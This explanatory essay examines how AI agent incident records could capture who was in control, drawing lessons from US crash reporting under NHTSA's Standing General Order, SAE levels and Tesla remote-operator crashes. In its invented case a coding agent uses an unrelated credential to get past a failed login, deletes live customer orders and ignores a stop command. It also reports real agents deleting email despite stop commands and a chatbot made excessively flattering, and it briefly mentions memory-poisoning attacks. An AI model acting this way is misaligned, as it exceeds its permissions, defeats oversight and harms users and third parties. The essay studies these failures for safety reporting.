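# How AI incident reports can record who or what was in control

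## What a record of control has to show

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or came close to doing so. An incident database collects these reports, and its schema sets the fields each report must include, the values each field permits, and their definitions. Two public databases supply much of the research material: the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository, which covers AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, counted 2,249 records in AIAAIC and 1,505 in AIID in June 2026. Most of this material comes from press coverage or submissions from the public. Some laws now also require companies to report incidents.

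*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the databases' definitions differ on whether harm that almost happened counts as an incident. AIID accepts near misses, while the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covers only events that led to actual harm. If an agent tries to wipe a company's data but fails because it used a wrong password, the attempt therefore qualifies for AIID but not under the OECD definition.

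A schema also limits what anyone can count afterwards. If a fact has no field, it may not be recorded at all, or it ends up in the free text and somebody has to extract it by hand. Wang and colleagues did this for 695 incidents, reading the linked source reports to work out how much each system was doing without a person. The reports described approval rules and background execution so rarely that the researchers settled for two bands, low and high autonomy.

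Regulators use these records to look for defects. If the same version of an agent fails in the same way under the same settings at six companies, the fault probably lies in the product, but a regulator can see the pattern only if every report names the version and the settings. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend reporting the exact model and system version partly for this reason. Researchers use the records to count different kinds of failure. Of the 60 cases in which people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it, Wang and colleagues placed 54 in the high-autonomy band. They placed only 5 of the 54 cases of unhealthy dependence on an AI system in that band. They draw no conclusion about how common either failure is, because the databases hold only what somebody made public. Calculating a rate would also require a figure for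 exposure, meaning how much people used the systems. Courts and insurers use the records to decide who pays, and they need evidence that will hold up when the other side challenges it.

Nobody has settled which of these purposes comes first. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of 23 experts on security incidents involving agents, describes the precise goal of incident reporting as undefined. The possible goals it lists include documenting the event, reproducing it, and providing forensic evidence for legal proceedings. Whatever the purpose, readers need to know who was acting and under what rules, which is a good reason to record those facts separately from the conclusions each reader will draw.

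### An invented case

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. It has some freedom to decide how to carry them out.

Suppose an engineer at a small online shop asks a coding agent to clear old test orders out of the staging database, the copy the company uses for testing. The agent reads the code and writes a plan. The engineer approves the plan, chooses the option that lets the agent work without further prompts, and goes to a meeting. The login for the staging database then fails. The agent finds a second credential in a configuration file, created months earlier by a colleague for another job, that also opens the live database. The agent uses it and starts deleting real customers' orders. When an alert arrives, the engineer presses stop from a phone, but it has no effect.

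| Time | Event | Controller | Autonomy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The engineer gives the agent the task | Engineer, then agent | Read only |
| 10:08 | The engineer approves the plan and turns off further prompts | Engineer, then agent | Changes to free action within limits |
| 10:14 | The staging login fails; the agent uses the second credential | Agent | Free action within limits |
| 10:15 | The agent starts deleting live orders | Agent | Free action within limits |
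| 10:33 | The engineer presses stop, without effect | Agent; the engineer attempts to take over | Free action within limits |
| 10:35 | The agent finishes | Agent | Free action within limits |

The table is a control timeline: a time-ordered list of controllers, autonomy settings and handoffs, from the first relevant instruction to the harm.

The controller is the person, organisation or system selecting the actions at a given moment. From 10:08 that is the agent, even though the engineer had the authority to step in. The international standards body ISO defines the term more narrowly in *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). There, a controller is an authorised human or other agent outside the AI system, so an AI system never controls itself. That definition suits engineers who are designing a stop button, but an incident record that used it could not list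 the agent as controller for the 27 minutes that matter most here.

The autonomy setting consists of the permissions and approval rules in force at a given moment, rather than the maximum autonomy the designers made possible. Pustozerova and colleagues make the same distinction between effective and theoretical autonomy, and they recommend documenting both. The invented agent's effective autonomy changed at 10:08, although its theoretical autonomy stayed the same all morning.

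A handoff is any transfer of control, or attempted transfer, between people, between systems, or between a person and a system. ISO divides a transfer into one party releasing control and another taking it over. This division is useful because one can happen without the other. At 10:08 the engineer released control and the agent took over, but when the engineer tried to take over at 10:33, the agent did not release control. Wang and colleagues describe a real case of an agent failing to release control, in which a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw delete her email. Her stop commands did not halt it, and by the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

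### Control, cause and liability

Suppose the shop has to report the event on a form with a single box marked "cause". It could justifiably write "AI error", "human error" or "misconfigured credential", because the box combines three questions.

One question is who was acting. The answer is a control attribution. In this case, the logs show that the agent selected the actions from 10:08 to 10:35, under a setting the engineer had chosen.

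What caused the harm is a separate question, and it has no single answer. Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident research in aviation and other fields, which treats an accident as the product of a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information around it. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent took in its situation, interpreted it, chose an action or carried it out; Ezell and colleagues stress that the label doesn't imply a human-like mind. The shop's case has all three. The agent made a cognitive error when it treated a failed login as an obstacle to get round. The contextual factor was a credential that gave access to more than its purpose required. The system factor was that no part of the scaffolding, the software that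 connects the model to its tools, checked which database the agent was about to change. If any one of these causes had been absent, the orders would probably have survived. The colleague who created the credential is also part of the cause but does not appear in the control timeline.

Who is answerable depends on contracts and law as well as on facts, so a complete log would not settle it. The engineer may have to answer to the shop, the shop to its customers, and perhaps the agent's vendor to the shop. Wang and colleagues point out that the person who delegates a task, the person it harms and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people. In one of their cases, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the place. That member had no connection with the agent or its user. They also argue that part of the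 responsibility can fall on whoever configured the deployment, who may not have been present.

Existing forms do not separate the questions. Sidhu and colleagues compared several and found that the European Commission's template includes the open question "What is the likely cause?", while the OECD's framework offers categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. An entry of "human error" could mean that a person was acting when the harm occurred, that a person made a mistake weeks before, or only that the reporter blames a person. The reporter is often a company with a stake in the answer, so the ambiguity is probably harmful.

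Naming the agent as controller does not excuse the people around it, as long as the report keeps control attribution separate from findings of fault. The record can also be evidence against those people. For example, the entry for 10:08 shows who turned off the prompts.

### Driving levels and permission modes

Road vehicles have a common vocabulary for shared control, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both. At both levels the human must supervise throughout. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is active, and engineers call it an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3 the user must be ready to take over when the vehicle requests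 it, perhaps with a few seconds' notice. Level 4 and 5 systems do not need anyone to take over. A Level 4 system works only under certain conditions, while a Level 5 system has no such limits.

Two rules in the standard matter for incident records. First, the level depends on which feature is active at the time, so a car that can drive itself at Level 4 is at Level 0 when its owner has everything switched off. Second, the levels describe the role that the designers expect each party to play. A driver who stops watching the road while a Level 1 cruise control is running is neglecting the role of driver but, in SAE International's words, "still has the role of driver".

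Expected and actual roles can differ greatly. In 2016 a Tesla driver died when the car drove under a tractor-trailer. Autopilot had been active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to supervise it. Wang and colleagues nonetheless coded the crash as high autonomy, because they went by the role people actually had at the moment of failure. An incident record should include both descriptions, because both are correct.

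The 2021 revision of the standard also added terms for people who are not in the vehicle. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* explains that remote assistance means giving a driverless vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot handle, and remote driving means taking over the braking, steering and acceleration. Only the remote driver is a controller under the definition above.

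Agents have no agreed scale like SAE's, although researchers have proposed several. Instead, they have permission modes, which determine what an agent may do before a person has to respond. The names vary by product, but three modes are common. In a read-only mode, the agent can inspect files and propose changes. In an ask-before-acting mode, it pauses for approval before most actions that change something. In the third, it acts freely within limits, such as one folder of files. Many products also have a mode that removes these limits. OpenAI's coding agent Codex labels this mode "danger-full-access".

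One word is seldom enough to describe a mode. OpenAI's *Permission modes* separates the sandbox, which determines what files and network resources the agent can reach, from the approval policy, which sets when it must pause. A company can change either independently. In the "auto" mode that Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes for its coding agent, Claude Code, a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user, and recent versions start most interactive sessions in that mode. A report that an action "passed review" therefore no longer implies that a person saw it. The middle modes can also allow more than their names suggest. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode, which a user might choose to avoid confirming every small change, also lets the agent delete files in its working folder without confirmation.

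Modes also change during a session, sometimes as a side effect of another action. When a Claude Code user approves a plan, the option they choose also takes the session out of planning mode and sets its next mode. The engineer's choice at 10:08 is modeled on this design. A report that gave only the starting mode would wrongly show the shop's agent as read-only while it was deleting orders.

### How far the comparison with crashes goes

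Crashes of partly automated vehicles are probably the closest to agent incidents among the events that regulators already record in bulk, because a person and a machine share control and the share can change several times in one trip. Aviation has older and richer reporting systems, but pilots are trained operators, whereas most drivers are ordinary users. Wang and colleagues draw a similar contrast between older research on supervising automation, which dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, and agents, which take open-ended tasks from ordinary users. Since 2021, US regulators have required named companies to report certain crashes under a Standing General Order, which provides a body of mandatory reports, with known faults, to learn from.

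The comparison with crashes fails in several ways. An investigator can count back in seconds from a crash's moment of impact, but many agent incidents have no such moment. Wang and colleagues describe how the website-building agent Lovable wrote an inverted login check into its users' applications, which let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. The harm might date from when the code was written, when each application launched or when the first intruder got in. Report forms do little to settle which date to use. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template has separate start, end and detection dates but does not formally define them, so the "end" could be the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped.

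The same case shows that incidents can be hard to count. A crash involves particular vehicles on a particular road, but one agent can run as thousands of copies. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether 170 faulty applications make one incident or 170. A single task may also have no single controller. SAE's model of driving has three primary actors: the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. But an agent can pass parts of its work to other agents, each with its own permissions, and several may act at once. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want reports to include the full chain of delegation, back to the person or agent who started it. They also warn that clocks on parallel systems can disagree, which may leave the order of events uncertain.

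Finally, an agent can do harm long after the instruction that led to it. Some agents keep a memory between sessions, and an attacker can plant text there that has no effect until a later task retrieves it. The timeline then has to start with the planting, which may be months before anyone notices damage. The European Union's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, and Pustozerova and colleagues caution that this period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up slowly.

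## How crash reports came to record automation

When US police attend a road crash, an officer fills in a form, mostly by choosing codes from lists. Each state designs its own form. To make the results comparable, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, publishes a recommended set of fields with the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices. This set, the Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria (MMUCC), is an incident schema that no state has to follow.

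### Automation on police forms

The fifth edition of the MMUCC (2017) added a three-part element on driving automation, and the sixth edition (2024) covers the same three points. The last column below shows the entries for a car whose driver had switched off its Level 2 system before the crash.

| Part | What the officer records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped | Whether the vehicle has a driving automation system | Yes |
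| Level | The SAE level of the system in the vehicle | Level 2 |
| Engaged | The level active at the time of the crash | No automation |

A form with only the first part would make this look like an automated crash, while one with only the last part would omit that a system was available, which matters if the driver wrongly believed it was on.

The officer often has no way to check the last entry and can honestly record only "Unknown". The outside of a wrecked car rarely shows whether software was steering. The driver may not know, or may have a reason to blame the car. The vehicle's own data might show what happened, but an officer needs special equipment to read it, and often the owner's consent or a warrant. Even manufacturers have trouble finding out. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, many Level 2 systems have limited ability to record whether they were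 engaged, and a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch.

States revise their crash report forms on their own schedules. If a form has no automation field, the officer can mention the system only in the written description. NHTSA's national record of fatal crashes, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, draws largely on state records, so information missing from those records is missing from the federal figures too. A researcher who reads every blank as "no automation" will undercount crashes that involved it. The undercount will probably be worse in states with older forms, which could make those states look misleadingly safe.

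### The 94% figure

Police forms describe crashes more than they explain them. NHTSA tried to explain a sample of crashes in its National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, in which investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, they identified the event that made it imminent, such as a car drifting out of its lane, and chose a single "critical reason" for that event, which could lie with a driver, a vehicle or the environment.

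In *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*, Singh (2015) weighted the sample to represent about 2.2 million crashes and reported that the critical reason lay with drivers in 94% of them, a figure that became famous. Vehicles and the environment accounted for about 2% each, and the critical reason was unknown in the rest.

Singh also explained that the critical reason is often the last failure in a chain of events, and warned readers not to treat it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. Suppose a driver comes over a hill too fast and hits the back of a queue at a junction just beyond it, and there was no warning sign. The critical reason would be the driver's speed, and the result would not show the missing sign or the decision to put the junction there. The survey's investigators also judged vehicles mainly by looking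 at them from the outside, so they were more likely to notice a bald tyre than an internal defect.

Many people ignored the warning. In 2017 the US Secretary of Transportation wrote in the introduction to the department's guidance on automated driving that human error was the major factor in 94% of fatal crashes. The survey behind that figure was not a sample of fatal crashes. Supporters of automated vehicles often used the figure to suggest that removing the driver would prevent nearly all crashes. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal accident investigator, urged the department to stop using it, saying that it relieved everyone other than drivers of responsibility.

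A single cause code would mislead even more when driving is partly automated. If a Level 2 system makes a mistake and the supervising driver doesn't catch it, the driver's failure is the last in the chain. Investigators who followed the survey's rule would therefore tend to assign such crashes to drivers, however poor the system's design was. The NTSB did better in its report on the 2016 Tesla crash by naming both the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, and adding that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for so long.

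A database of agent incidents risks the same mistake. If a user has to approve each of an agent's actions, the approval is always the last human act before the harm. If the database allows only one code per incident, that code will usually point to the user.

### An order to named companies

Besides police data, NHTSA had the "early warning" reports that manufacturers file under older regulations. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why these were of little use for studying automation. Manufacturers file them only once a quarter and do not have to report a death unless someone has already made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports also do not identify which vehicles had automated driving or driver assistance.

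On June 29, 2021, NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report certain crashes directly. It covers automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 advanced driver assistance systems (Level 2 ADAS).

NHTSA issued the order under the existing vehicle safety statute, which lets the agency require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions", according to the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The statute also treats both kinds of system as motor vehicle equipment, so manufacturers must recall any that have a safety defect. NHTSA uses the reports to look for such defects.

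The Paperwork Reduction Act limits this power. It requires a federal agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before collecting information from the public. Nobody has to answer a request that lacks a valid approval number. According to NHTSA (2021), OMB first approved the crash reports on June 30, 2021, for only six months. NHTSA has had to seek renewals since.

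The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with a copy. Private owners, independent dealers and government bodies have no duty to report. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) put the original number of companies at 108, including carmakers, robotics firms, ride-hailing companies and software developers. By May 2026 the number was 106. Apple and Cruise, for example, were on the 2023 list but not the 2025 one.

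One company may have built the vehicle, another developed its driving system and a third operated it on the day of the crash, and the order can apply to all three. Similarly, one company may train an AI agent's model, another build the product and a third deploy it.

### From notice to report

A hypothetical crash shows how the rules have worked since June 2025. A driver on a US highway has a Level 2 system switched on when the car hits the back of a van. The van's air bag deploys, but nobody is badly hurt. Three weeks later, the driver writes to the car's manufacturer, alleging that the car steered itself into the van.

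The letter gives the manufacturer "notice", which sets the deadline for reporting the crash. Notice can come from any source, including news reports, lawsuits and data sent by the vehicle. An allegation counts as notice, so the manufacturer must report the crash even if it has not verified the account or disagrees with it.

The manufacturer then works through the order's conditions:

1. The event was a crash, meaning a physical impact that caused, or allegedly caused, damage, injury or death. The car need not have touched anything itself, as long as its steering, braking or other behaviour allegedly contributed to someone else's impact.
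2. It happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States.
3. The system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.
4. The outcome was serious enough. An air bag opening in any of the vehicles involved meets this condition.

The manufacturer therefore has five calendar days from receiving the letter to file a report through NHTSA's website. Suppose it obtains the car's data the following month and learns that the driver switched the system off by braking two seconds before the impact. This is new information about engagement, so the manufacturer must file an updated report by the 15th of the month after it obtained the data. However, NHTSA does not require a company to look for further details once it has reported.

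The outcomes that trigger a report differ between the two kinds of system:

| Outcome | ADS engaged | Level 2 ADAS engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, air bag deployment, or a vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
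| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |
| Less damage, after another vehicle hit the automated vehicle | No report | No report |

A vulnerable road user is anyone not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, including pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Companies must file monthly reports by the 15th of the month after they receive notice. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA justifies the broader reporting requirements for ADS by saying that these systems perform the whole driving task without a driver's involvement.

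A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil fine of as much as $27,874 a day for each violation. If the violations are related, the fines can add up to no more than $139,356,994. NHTSA can also refer the company to the Department of Justice, which can sue to compel an answer.

NHTSA uses the form as a screening tool. An analyst reads each report to decide whether the crash deserves a closer look. NHTSA estimates that this review takes about 15 minutes for three-quarters of reports, and that a company spends about two hours preparing each report.

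### Fields that bear on control

The original form of 2021 already had several fields about who or what was driving. Its data dictionary, NHTSA's *Incident Report Form*, gives these permitted values:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Driver or operator type | Consumer; in-vehicle (commercial or test); remote (commercial or test); in-vehicle and remote; none; other; unknown |
| ADS equipped | Yes; no; unknown |
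| Automation system engaged | ADAS; ADS; unknown |
| ADAS or ADS version | Hardware and software version numbers |
| Operating entity | Name of the operator |
| Within operational design domain | Yes; no; unknown |
| Source of notice | Complaint or claim; telematics; field report; law enforcement; testing; media; other |
| Data availability | Event data recorder; telematics; video; police report; complaints; other; no data; unknown |
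| Narrative | Free text, including the features engaged and any disengagements before the crash |

The operational design domain is the conditions the system was designed to work in, such as certain roads, areas or times of day. Telematics is data the vehicle transmits to the company. The source and data fields help a reader judge how far to trust the entries that describe control. A report that a system was engaged is more credible if the vehicle's recorder is available than if the only evidence is a customer's complaint.

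The form has no field for cause or fault. A company reports which system was engaged, what the vehicle was doing and who was hurt, and NHTSA can investigate later whether there was a defect. Keeping these steps separate is probably the order's most useful lesson for AI incident forms. A company can report that its system was engaged without conceding that the system caused the crash, so it has less reason to dispute the entry. This also avoids the problem with the 94% figure, because nobody has to choose a single reason for the crash.

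Unlike the police element, the form has no field for the SAE level, so a Level 3 car and a Level 4 taxi with nobody at the wheel both appear as "ADS". The operator field may help tell them apart, but it describes people rather than the system. In 2026 NHTSA answered requests for more detail by saying that it can obtain the exact level during a follow-up investigation. NHTSA has the legal powers to do this, but outside researchers have only the public file.

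The form also has no structured field for a sequence of control changes. If a driver switched a system on, overrode it and then switched it on again, the company can describe this only in the narrative, parts of which it may ask NHTSA to keep confidential.

### What changed in 2023 and 2025

NHTSA has amended the order three times. Its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which took effect six weeks after the original, only moved reporting from a PDF form to a website. The other two amendments changed what the record contains.

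| | 2021 | From May 15, 2023 | From June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after a death or hospital transport | One day, with an update on day ten | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days |
| Deadline after only an air bag deployment or tow-away | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days | Five days, but no report for Level 2 tow-aways |
| Minor ADS crashes | All, monthly | All, monthly | Some, monthly |
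| Definition of "engaged" | None | Includes attempts to engage the system | Same as 2023 |
| Version of the system | One field | Separate system, hardware and software fields | One "automation feature version" |
| Later updates | Any materially new information | Any materially new information | New information in nine fields |
| Maximum daily penalty per violation | $22,992 | $26,315 | $27,874 |

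NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) mostly added detail. It defined "engaged" for the first time and extended reporting to crashes where someone had tried to hand control to the system, even if the system did not take control. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, considered the new five-day deadline the most significant change for ADS companies. The industry had objected to reporting minor incidents on the same schedule as deaths, since a company may have an automated vehicle towed for reasons unrelated to the crash's severity.

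The change log in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) lists the fields added in 2023, including separate fields for hardware and software versions. The software field let analysts look for repeated crashes involving one release, where the company had not claimed that the version was confidential. New fields also recorded any federal exemption and any state or local permit the vehicle was running under. These can bear on control, because a permit may determine whether a trained person has to be in the vehicle. Another new field named other companies that should be reporting the same crash. NHTSA also renamed "highest injury severity" as "highest injury severity alleged", which made it clearer that an entry might be unproven.

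The 2025 amendment mostly removed requirements, because NHTSA wanted to cut paperwork while keeping the reports most useful in its investigations. NHTSA explained that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while its own follow-up often did not begin for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. Duplicate reports from several companies had added little and sometimes caused confusion, so one company may now report for all of them unless another has materially different information.

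These reasons are fairly convincing for an agency screening for defects, but several of the changes make the data less useful for studying who was in control.

The instructions for the 2025 form, for example, refer to a single "automation feature version", which NHTSA describes as a name, "such as a trade name or other designator". A trade name can stay the same through many software updates, so two reports with the same version entry might concern systems that behave quite differently.

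NHTSA has also changed how it sorts crashes for its public charts. It used to identify ADS crashes by the "ADS equipped" field, but after streamlining the form it began to use the type of system engaged. The engaged type better indicates who or what was in control, but unlike the police element, it doesn't show whether a driver using a Level 2 feature had left an available ADS off.

Companies must also update their reports in fewer cases. Before 2025, any materially new information required an update. Now the duty covers only nine fields: the vehicle identification number, engagement status, source, highest alleged severity, damage to the vehicle, its movement before the crash, air bag deployment, data availability and the narrative. None of these clearly covers the type of operator or the version, so a company that learns it got either wrong would have to update its report only if it treated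 the correction as new information for the narrative.

The 2025 version also no longer covers some crashes. Earlier versions covered any crash that "involved" a vulnerable road user, including one who never touched a vehicle but allegedly contributed to the crash. Suppose a car with its Level 2 system engaged swerves around a cyclist and hits a parked van, but no air bag opens and no one goes to hospital. Under the 2021 and 2023 versions, the manufacturer had to report this within one day. Since June 2025 it has not had to report it, because the car did not strike the cyclist. Such a crash could still reveal a good deal about how the driver and the system shared control.

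In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports noted that the department had kept the program, but objected to the new exemptions and complained that the amendment did little about companies that fail to report crashes. The amendment also ended the requirement to file a monthly report even when there was nothing new. Those reports had distinguished companies with no crashes to report from companies that had not replied.

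### The 2026 renewal and the latest numbers

The third amendment, issued on April 24, 2025, keeps the reporting duty in place until April 2028. The order's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act runs on a separate schedule. OMB last granted a three-year approval on March 6, 2023, for the previous version of the order. In May 2026, NHTSA asked OMB to reinstate the approval for another three years, with the 2025 changes. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which it would not have to reissue every few years.

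NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal. Most supported it, but many asked for changes, and NHTSA kept the order as it was. One commenter wanted to exempt Level 2 systems, but the agency refused because reports on these systems had informed numerous investigations. Others wanted it to require reports of near misses and of cases where the automation successfully intervened, but it declined because of the extra work for companies. It also rejected independent verification of reports, arguing that the delay would keep it from hearing about crashes while the evidence was fresh.

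These answers make sense for an early-warning system, but an AI incident database may need a different rule for near misses. An agent that tries to delete a database and fails may leave a complete log, while a car that brakes in time leaves little evidence. A report of the agent's failed attempt could take little work to produce and be as informative about control as a report of actual harm.

By mid-2026 the public files for the third version covered reports from June 16, 2025, to May 15, 2026. For the renewal, NHTSA estimated how many reports it expects in a year:

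| Type of report | Level 2 ADAS | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| First report, within five days | 3,704 | 2,810 |
| First report, monthly | None required | 2,615 |
| Updates | 333 | 112 |

These figures are projections, although NHTSA found its Level 2 figure consistent with the number of reports it had received under the new rules. The two columns total 9,574 reports. The number of separate crashes will be somewhat lower, because some reports are updates on crashes the agency already knows about, and two companies may still report the same crash.

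The counts of first reports, 5,425 for ADS and 3,704 for Level 2, cannot be used to compare their safety. ADS companies must report many minor crashes that Level 2 manufacturers can leave out, and they usually have much better data about what their vehicles were doing. The order also does not require companies to report how far their vehicles travel, so the counts cannot be converted into crashes per mile. When commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to add total mileage, it declined, explaining that the order was not designed to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons and that it could ask for mileage when it investigated a particular company.

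## Identifying the controller

Four parties might be driving a robotaxi when it crashes: an ordinary driver at the wheel, a safety operator who rides along and steps in when the automated system makes a mistake, a remote operator who takes over from another building, or the automated system itself. A form that offered only "human" or "machine" would group the three humans together, although an investigator would ask different questions about each. For example, a remote operator works through a mobile data link, so delayed video rather than carelessness might have caused the crash.

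NHTSA's form does separate people in the vehicle from people elsewhere. Even so, some recent reports from Tesla leave it unclear who was driving.

### Tesla's remote operators

In May 2026 a Tesla robotaxi stopped on a dead-end street in Houston and needed help to get out. While a remote operator was helping, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the report on this crash was the first of Tesla's 22 reports on automated driving crashes to list a remote operator in the driver field.

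Electrek also described two earlier crashes of this kind, which became public only when Tesla stopped withholding its narratives in May. In July 2025, an on-board safety monitor asked for help because the car would not move forward. The remote operator accelerated, turned left, went over a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote operator took over a stopped car and drove it into a construction barricade. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) reported two more in October, making five. By late November, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in all since July 2025.

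The website Platform Aeronaut republishes NHTSA's records. The table compares two of them: *Report 13781-14043* (2026), on the barricade, and *Report 13781-15395* (2026), on the tree stump.

| | Austin, January 2026 | Houston, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator's role in the narrative | "took over vehicle control" | "continued to recover the vehicle" |
| Safety monitor on board | Yes | Not mentioned |
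| Driver or operator type | None | Remote (Commercial / Test) |
| Automation | ADS, "Verified Engaged" | ADS, "Verified Engaged" |
| Operating entity | Tesla Inc | Tesla Inc |

The "None" in the January record looks wrong. NHTSA defines it as meaning that no individual was responsible for any part of the driving, but the narrative describes a remote operator driving and a monitor in the car. The form has a value for that combination, "In-Vehicle and Remote". The field may have been left blank, since some software displays an empty field as "None", and Electrek described this field in Tesla's other reports as either blank or listing someone in the vehicle. A blank would mean only that nobody answered the question. A schema for agents could avoid this ambiguity by rejecting blanks and using a value such as "no person involved".

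Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), about a stopped Tesla and an SUV, also lists "None", although a safety monitor was again on board. EVwire collected 17 Tesla narratives from July 2025 to March 2026 and noted that most of the crashes happened with a monitor in the car. A researcher who used only the coded field could therefore overlook a person who may have been able to intervene.

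The Houston entry is better, but it doesn't establish who was driving either. NHTSA's definition of "Remote" covers anyone outside the vehicle who is capable of driving it, acting as a fallback or giving assistance, so Tesla could correctly have used the same code for someone who steered the car into the stump and for someone who only suggested a way out. Electrek read the entry as Tesla telling the government that a person elsewhere was driving. The narrative supports that reading better than the code does, but its term for the person is "remote assistance operator", and SAE doesn't define remote assistance as driving.

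"Verified Engaged" may be accurate in both records. The order's window opens 30 seconds before a crash, so "ADS" would be the right answer if the remote operator took over 20 seconds before the car hit the barricade, even though a person was driving at impact. Motorhead found the same status on all five reports. Such crashes therefore appear as ADS crashes in NHTSA's public charts.

The operating entity field can add to the confusion. In the text of the order, NHTSA uses "operator" for the company running an ADS vehicle, but in the driver or operator field the word refers to a person. A schema for agents needs separate words for the company and the person.

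Companies also differ in how they use remote staff. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, quoted by Electrek, Waymo wrote that its remote staff offer guidance, which the automated system can accept or reject, and do not drive. Waymo described one exception, a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph at fixed steering angles, which it said it had never used outside training. If it ever does, the record should probably name the person as controller, because the person would choose when the car moved, leaving the automated system little to decide.

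These five crashes do not show that remote driving is dangerous. Crash reports exclude takeovers that went well, so every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, as Lambert's summary states. Tesla doesn't publish how often its remote operators step in. Motorhead found no remote operator driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, but this probably reflects how those companies use remote staff more than how safe remote driving is. In four of the five Tesla crashes, the car had already stopped or could not proceed when the remote operator took over, so blaming only the operator would overlook what led to the takeover.

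A better form would list every person or system that could control the vehicle and, in a separate field, name the one selecting its movements at impact. For the January crash, the list would include the automated system, the remote operator, and the safety monitor if that person could stop the car. The second field would name only the remote operator.

### The parties behind an agent

An agent incident can involve more parties than a crash, and some of them may never have dealt with each other. A record should name each one separately. The right-hand column uses the earlier invented case in which a coding agent deleted an online shop's orders.

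| Party | Role | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the underlying model | The company that trained the model |
| Maker of the agent software | Builds the scaffolding and sets the default permissions | The coding agent's vendor |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work and connects it to accounts and data | The shop |
| User | Gives the agent its task | The engineer |
| Agent instance | Selects the actions in a particular session | The session that began at 10:00 |
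| Sub-agent | Does work that another agent passes to it | None |
| Outsider | Plants text that redirects the agent | None |

One company can appear in several rows. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and makes Claude Code. The record should still repeat the company's name in each row, because the next incident may involve the same model inside another company's software.

Most of these parties are not controllers. For example, a developer that finished training a model months earlier was not selecting anything at 10:14. The record still names the developer so that an investigator knows whom to ask and who might be able to fix the fault.

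Ezell and colleagues give examples of faults that different parties would have to fix. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, which nobody outside the company could easily have worked out. The following month xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, so fixing it did not require retraining the model. The scaffolding, which is the software around the model, can also fail while the model works properly. For example, a coding agent may leave a bug in place because the scaffolding doesn't pass on all the error messages.

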